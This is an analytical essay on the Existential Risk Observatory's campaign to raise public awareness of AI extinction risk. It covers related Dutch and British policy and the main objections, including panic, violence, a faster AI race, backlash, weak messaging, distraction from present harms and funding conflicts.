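ERO's home country, the Netherlands, had a policy success in 2023, when parliament passed a motion on AI safety research. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, the D66 MP who later spoke at ERO's second Amsterdam evening, proposed it on 28 March. *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2023) asks the government to consider how it can encourage new research on AI safety, for example through the national research council NWO. It cites an earlier warning from the WRR, a council of scholars that advises the government, that AI applications should be in line with society's norms and values. The motion doesn't mention extinction.

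All parties voted for the motion on 4 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). It committed the government to almost nothing, which makes unanimity easier. On the same day, MPs rejected a motion that would have required public bodies to register all their high-risk algorithms.

ERO may have had some influence on the motion. Its 2022 op-eds had asked for extra AI safety research, which is what the motion is about. By its first debate, ERO had also met several MPs and their assistants and had a volunteer lobbyist, according to its post *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk awareness*. But the post mentions the motion only as something parliament had done before the debate, and ERO claims no credit for it. Dekker-Abdulaziz or her staff could settle the matter by saying where the idea came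 from. Even if it came from ERO, it would have reached parliament through lobbying or an op-ed rather than public pressure, since there is no sign that Dutch voters were asking for alignment research in March 2023.

### Policy in 2026

Policy has continued to change as ERO's figure for American awareness has risen from 24% to 34%, but it is hard to link the two. In March 2026 a member of ControlAI's coalition submitted an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill (ControlAI, 2026). The amendment described superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight", which is close to ERO's own concern, but the bill was British and the amendment came from a group that lobbies lawmakers directly. On 3 July the Dutch government published its *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026). The strategy describes shared risks including dependence on a few non-European providers,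 cyberattacks and disinformation, and also aims to build up Europe's AI capacity. ERO has published no comparable awareness series for either country.

Even if a wave of American laws came just after the rise in awareness, that would not show that one led to the other. Alarming incidents can influence voters and politicians at the same time, and a political fight over AI makes news, which raises awareness. Barten has wondered whether awareness has a tipping point, which he understood from research on other subjects to lie between 10% and 25%. ERO's figure is now past that range, but nobody could use one curve from one country to distinguish a tipping point from the effect of a summer of bad news about AI companies.

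Comparing districts would help more. If awareness caused policy, legislators from districts where awareness rose fastest should become more likely to sponsor or vote for AI safety bills, and only after awareness had risen. A campaign group could test this properly by choosing districts at random, buying advertising or placing op-eds in their local papers, and comparing their representatives' votes with those of representatives from the other districts. The group could also check records of constituents' messages to see whether the extra awareness reached the representatives.

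## Objections: alarm, backlash, distraction and a faster race

Even if public awareness leads to safety laws, a campaign to raise it could do harm. Some critics work on AI safety themselves and share ERO's fear of extinction, but think that publicity could cause panic, provoke a backlash or speed up the race to build powerful AI. Digital-rights groups and AI ethicists mostly object to the focus on extinction, which they think draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Nearly all of these critics write about extinction campaigns in general, but Colin van Heezik's article in De Groene Amsterdammer specifically discusses ERO and its funding.

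### Panic, passivity and violence

In ERO's early years, some effective altruists expected blunt public talk about AI to cause chaos, with stock markets crashing and people breaking the law because they thought the end was near. When he introduced ERO in 2021, Otto Barten listed panic, depression, passivity, politicisation and the crowding out of other topics as possible side effects. He said that books, and articles in outlets such as The Guardian and The Economist, had already brought the subject to a general audience. ERO had looked at social media responses and had not seen these effects "to any significant extent".

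This is fairly weak evidence. Barten didn't say how many responses ERO had read or how it had chosen them. Comments might reveal panic, but someone who quietly gives up on the future is unlikely to say so in a comment. Subjects also become partisan over years of political fighting, and a few comment threads can't rule that out. There was also little coverage to respond to. ERO later estimated that a typical news outlet published perhaps a few articles a year on extinction from AI, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate.

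The evidence is somewhat better now. By ERO's measure, far more Americans are now aware of the risk, and there is no sign of general panic. As for passivity, participants in ERO's second experiment became slightly more willing to vote in a referendum on a pause, and the fearful article in Johanna's experiment increased support for a federal regulator. But ERO didn't follow up with its participants, so they could have become resigned later.

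ERO also argued that one poor article was unlikely to do much damage, since so many books, articles and talks had changed so little, and that this left room to experiment. But an article with too little influence to do harm probably can't do much good either. The argument was also more reassuring when few people had heard of the risk.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, raises the danger of violence, which is missing from Barten's 2021 list. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising alarm about extinction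 before building a broad coalition that could have channelled people's fear and anger into politics.

Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and who sees no lawful way to stop them, may plausibly conclude that violence is the lesser evil. But this is one attack, and the article gives a good counterexample. Climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, and oil executives haven't faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Many of those who cheered the attack online also seemed angry at powerful billionaires, and they could have felt that way without reading about extinction.

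ERO's debates and treaty proposal give frightened people something lawful to support. But newspaper readers can't vote for a treaty, so an op-ed would better address the worry raised in Transformer if it ended with a more ordinary step, such as writing to an MP about a particular bill.

### A faster race

People in AI safety had an older reason for keeping quiet: they feared that attention might start a race to build superintelligence. According to Transformer, they have turned out to be partly right. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the risk to a wide audience in 2014, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. This is an awkward precedent for ERO, because some readers who took Bostrom's warning seriously responded by building more powerful AI themselves.

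ERO took precautions against information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. It asked researchers at leading existential-risk organisations for feedback, and it studied how those organisations wrote for major publications to imitate their content and style. It also decided to point out weaknesses that someone should fix without publishing technical details of the risks.

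These rules might keep an op-ed from including instructions for making a virus, but they do little to prevent an AI race. Even without technical details, the claim that AI could become powerful enough to overpower humanity may tempt a government or an investor to pursue the technology. ERO can't explain its fear without making that claim.

Barten has partly conceded the point. In a forum comment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly everything people can, he wrote that learning how powerful AGI could be is often a first step towards worrying about it, though not for everyone. He thought leading politicians' awareness of AGI was perhaps hopeful for a treaty, but added that it "may also increase risk through other paths".

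How serious this is depends on the audience. Most newspaper readers can't build advanced AI, and ERO's first experiment found no increase in support for military involvement. Politicians and investors could speed up AI development, but they now hear about AI's power from the companies that sell it, so one more article probably makes little difference. Bostrom's readers in 2014 had far fewer other sources.

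ERO's debates with MPs deserve more caution than its op-eds, because a politician could leave a debate convinced mainly that their own country must be the first to build powerful AI. ERO could test for this effect by asking the politicians it invites, before and after each event, whether they want their country to build more powerful AI.

### Would a popular movement backfire?

Anton Leicht argues in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement is likely to do more harm than good. Leicht writes about AI policy and wants safety rules to succeed, but he thinks useful rules have to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. He also expects most supporters to join over other concerns, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big technology companies, and eventually to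 pull the movement towards those causes.

Leicht also worries that campaigners could ruin the support they already have. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety groups had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured. Experts could lose credibility too, because opponents would blame them for whatever the most extreme protesters said.

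Leicht doesn't mention ERO, and part of his argument doesn't apply to it because ERO has no mass membership that could drift towards another cause. But ERO works openly with PauseAI, and its funders also support other safety groups, so opponents could easily link them all. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty partly meets the objection about outdated demands, since its terms would apply only once agreed warning signs appeared. But it also uses a threshold of computing power, which Leicht names as a kind of rule that dates quickly.

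The best reply to Leicht came from Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) challenges the caution of policy experts more directly. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers about extinction, thinks policy organisations care so much about respectability because they assume that persuasion is the hard part. In his view, most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the risk.

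Alfour's diagnosis is close to ERO's. It is compatible with much of what Leicht says, because a newspaper can inform people without anyone organising them. But ERO can't rely on this distinction between informing and organising for long, because it now counts on public pressure to produce laws.

### Jobs and children as better messages

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors agree with ERO that politicians need public pressure, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to create that pressure. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

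Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On average, each person saw each message about three times. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, then compared how the themes did.

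Jobs was the top theme, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came only fourth. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these explanations from research on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI.

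This result is compatible with ERO's finding that an article about extinction makes people more concerned. People in the test had to rank the messages, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made them keener to act. The test also lacked a control group that saw no message. It therefore supports the claim that extinction is a weaker theme than jobs, but not the researchers' stronger claim that it is ineffective.

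ERO's indicators mostly measured beliefs and concern rather than action. Someone could read an op-ed, add AI to her list of extinction risks and still feel that a message about her children would be more likely to make her sign a petition.

ERO should still take the ranking seriously, because its theory of change depends on people acting. But participants only predicted what would move them, and the researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. People in those groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The children's messages look safer, since all three did about equally well.

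Getting the right law is the harder problem for a campaign about jobs or children. Parents worried about chatbots may be satisfied with age limits, which would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Trippenbach and his co-authors hope that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could then cover catastrophic risks too. They concede that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports one encouraging finding, that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers.

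An experiment could compare the two strategies directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an article about extinction, an article about children or no article, then invite everyone to write to their representative in favour of the same law on advanced AI. The number of letters would be better evidence of mobilisation than either ERO's surveys or the ranking of messages.

### Does extinction distract from present harm?

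Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft who helped build the AI Now Institute in New York, told van Heezik that the story about existential risk diverts attention from risks that already exist. He called superintelligence a convenient frame for technology companies that want to avoid regulation. In a 2023 interview with Computable, an IT trade magazine, he said people were ignoring problems including the environmental damage AI causes, its use to influence elections and the psychological harm to badly paid workers who label training data. He also said talk of superintelligence frightens the public and policymakers and helps companies argue that they know best how to regulate it.

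Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They showed people in Britain and the United States five headlines on one of three topics: existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. In the first study, the existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing both existential and immediate harm. One result in the second study suggested distraction, as people who saw those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. Overall, people remained more worried about immediate harms.

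Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich news release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But Dobbe's main concern is how companies and governments behave, which the experiments didn't measure. Parliaments have limited time for legislation, so one issue could still displace the other there even if the public cares about both.

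Britain's behaviour in 2023 fits Dobbe's account. Rishi Sunak took up the warning about extinction but avoided regulation, while trade unions and human rights groups complained that his summit left out the people most affected by AI. Sunak might have avoided regulation anyway. California's SB-1047 supports ERO's case better, because even if companies use the fear of extinction to avoid rules, that fear can also lead to rules they have to fight.

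Dobbe also objects to the usual technical remedy. In an opinion piece for the research programme AlgoSoc, he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and argued that more reliable software isn't necessarily safer. He compared AI to a hammer when speaking to van Heezik, because a hammer's safety depends on how and where people use it. This objection is serious for companies that promise to make superintelligence safe by training it better, but much less so for ERO, which wants governments to restrict the development of such models. If they are unsafe by design, as Dobbe says, restricting them looks more reasonable.

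Critics like Dobbe also say that there is no scientific evidence for extinction by AI. PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma asked van Heezik in reply how much that matters when the danger is so serious, and said that conceivable scenarios were reason enough for research and precaution. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a Nature editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives", argues more carefully that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Meindertsma's version goes too far, because people can conceive of countless disasters and can't prepare for them all, so a campaigner still has to argue that this one is reasonably likely.

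Not every digital-rights group rejects the long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take these risks seriously, but argue that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both undermine effective governance. An ERO article that demanded independent audits might satisfy them more easily than one that dwelt on human extinction.

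### The allies who would not sign

The initiators of the Dutch petition of June 2023 included Meindertsma, former D66 member of parliament Kees Verhoeven and former VVD campaign strategist Mark Thiessen. According to Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI*, they wanted European rules on AI before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. They also wanted every ministry to work out where AI would have a fundamental influence, and they pointed to the failure to control the market power, privacy violations and disinformation that came with the internet.

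Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two Dutch organisations that work on technology and society, refused to sign, although digital-rights groups could have been expected to support much of this, especially with extinction toned down. Van Heezik attributes the refusal to an aversion among such groups to talk of existential risk, but he quotes neither organisation on its reasons. Meindertsma saw no conflict and said that people who worry about existential risk also pay attention to the other dangers.

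That may well be true of Meindertsma, but it didn't persuade the two organisations. If van Heezik is right about the reason, editing the text would not have been enough, and the initiators would have done better to draft the demands with these groups. ERO wasn't among the named initiators, but it would face the same resistance if it looked for Dutch partners.

Bits of Freedom remains critical. In *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* ("Now that the AI monster turns on its maker"), published in September 2026, its policy adviser Nadia Benaissa calls the latest warnings from AI companies hysteria. She argues that AI already kills people, citing Israeli weapons in Gaza and American bombing in Iran, and suggests that company leaders became alarmed only when they might be among the victims. Philip Ball makes a related charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the magazine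 Prospect, calling extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Benaissa criticizes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and doesn't mention ERO, but she and ERO want some of the same things. She complains that the EU's AI Act won't fully apply until August 2028, partly because of lobbying by American technology companies, and that it exempts military uses. ERO could support her on both points without giving up its own message. Military AI is the more promising common ground because autonomous weapons also appear in scenarios of human extinction.

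### Jaan Tallinn's money

Van Heezik's criticism of ERO's funding is the objection aimed most directly at the organisation. He points out that ERO's funder Jaan Tallinn has a stake in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI by presenting itself as the safer developer, so public concern about AI safety could benefit Tallinn's investment. He adds that this doesn't mean technology billionaires are conspiring.

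He overstates the connection by calling Tallinn a co-founder of ERO. In his launch post, Barten names himself as the founder, lists a board without Tallinn and says that ERO was funding itself. Tallinn therefore didn't create ERO's strategy, although his money may have helped it survive.

The conflict of interest is still real, and it has become more awkward now that Anthropic's chief executive publicly warns about losing control of AI. But ERO's proposals count in its favour, because Barten has argued for a pause and for a treaty that would bind every leading developer, including Anthropic. Strict rules could still help a large company by keeping smaller competitors out, but a halt to building more powerful models would be unlikely to enrich one of its investors. Van Heezik's suspicion would be more convincing if ERO told its readers that Anthropic could be trusted to build superintelligence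 safely.
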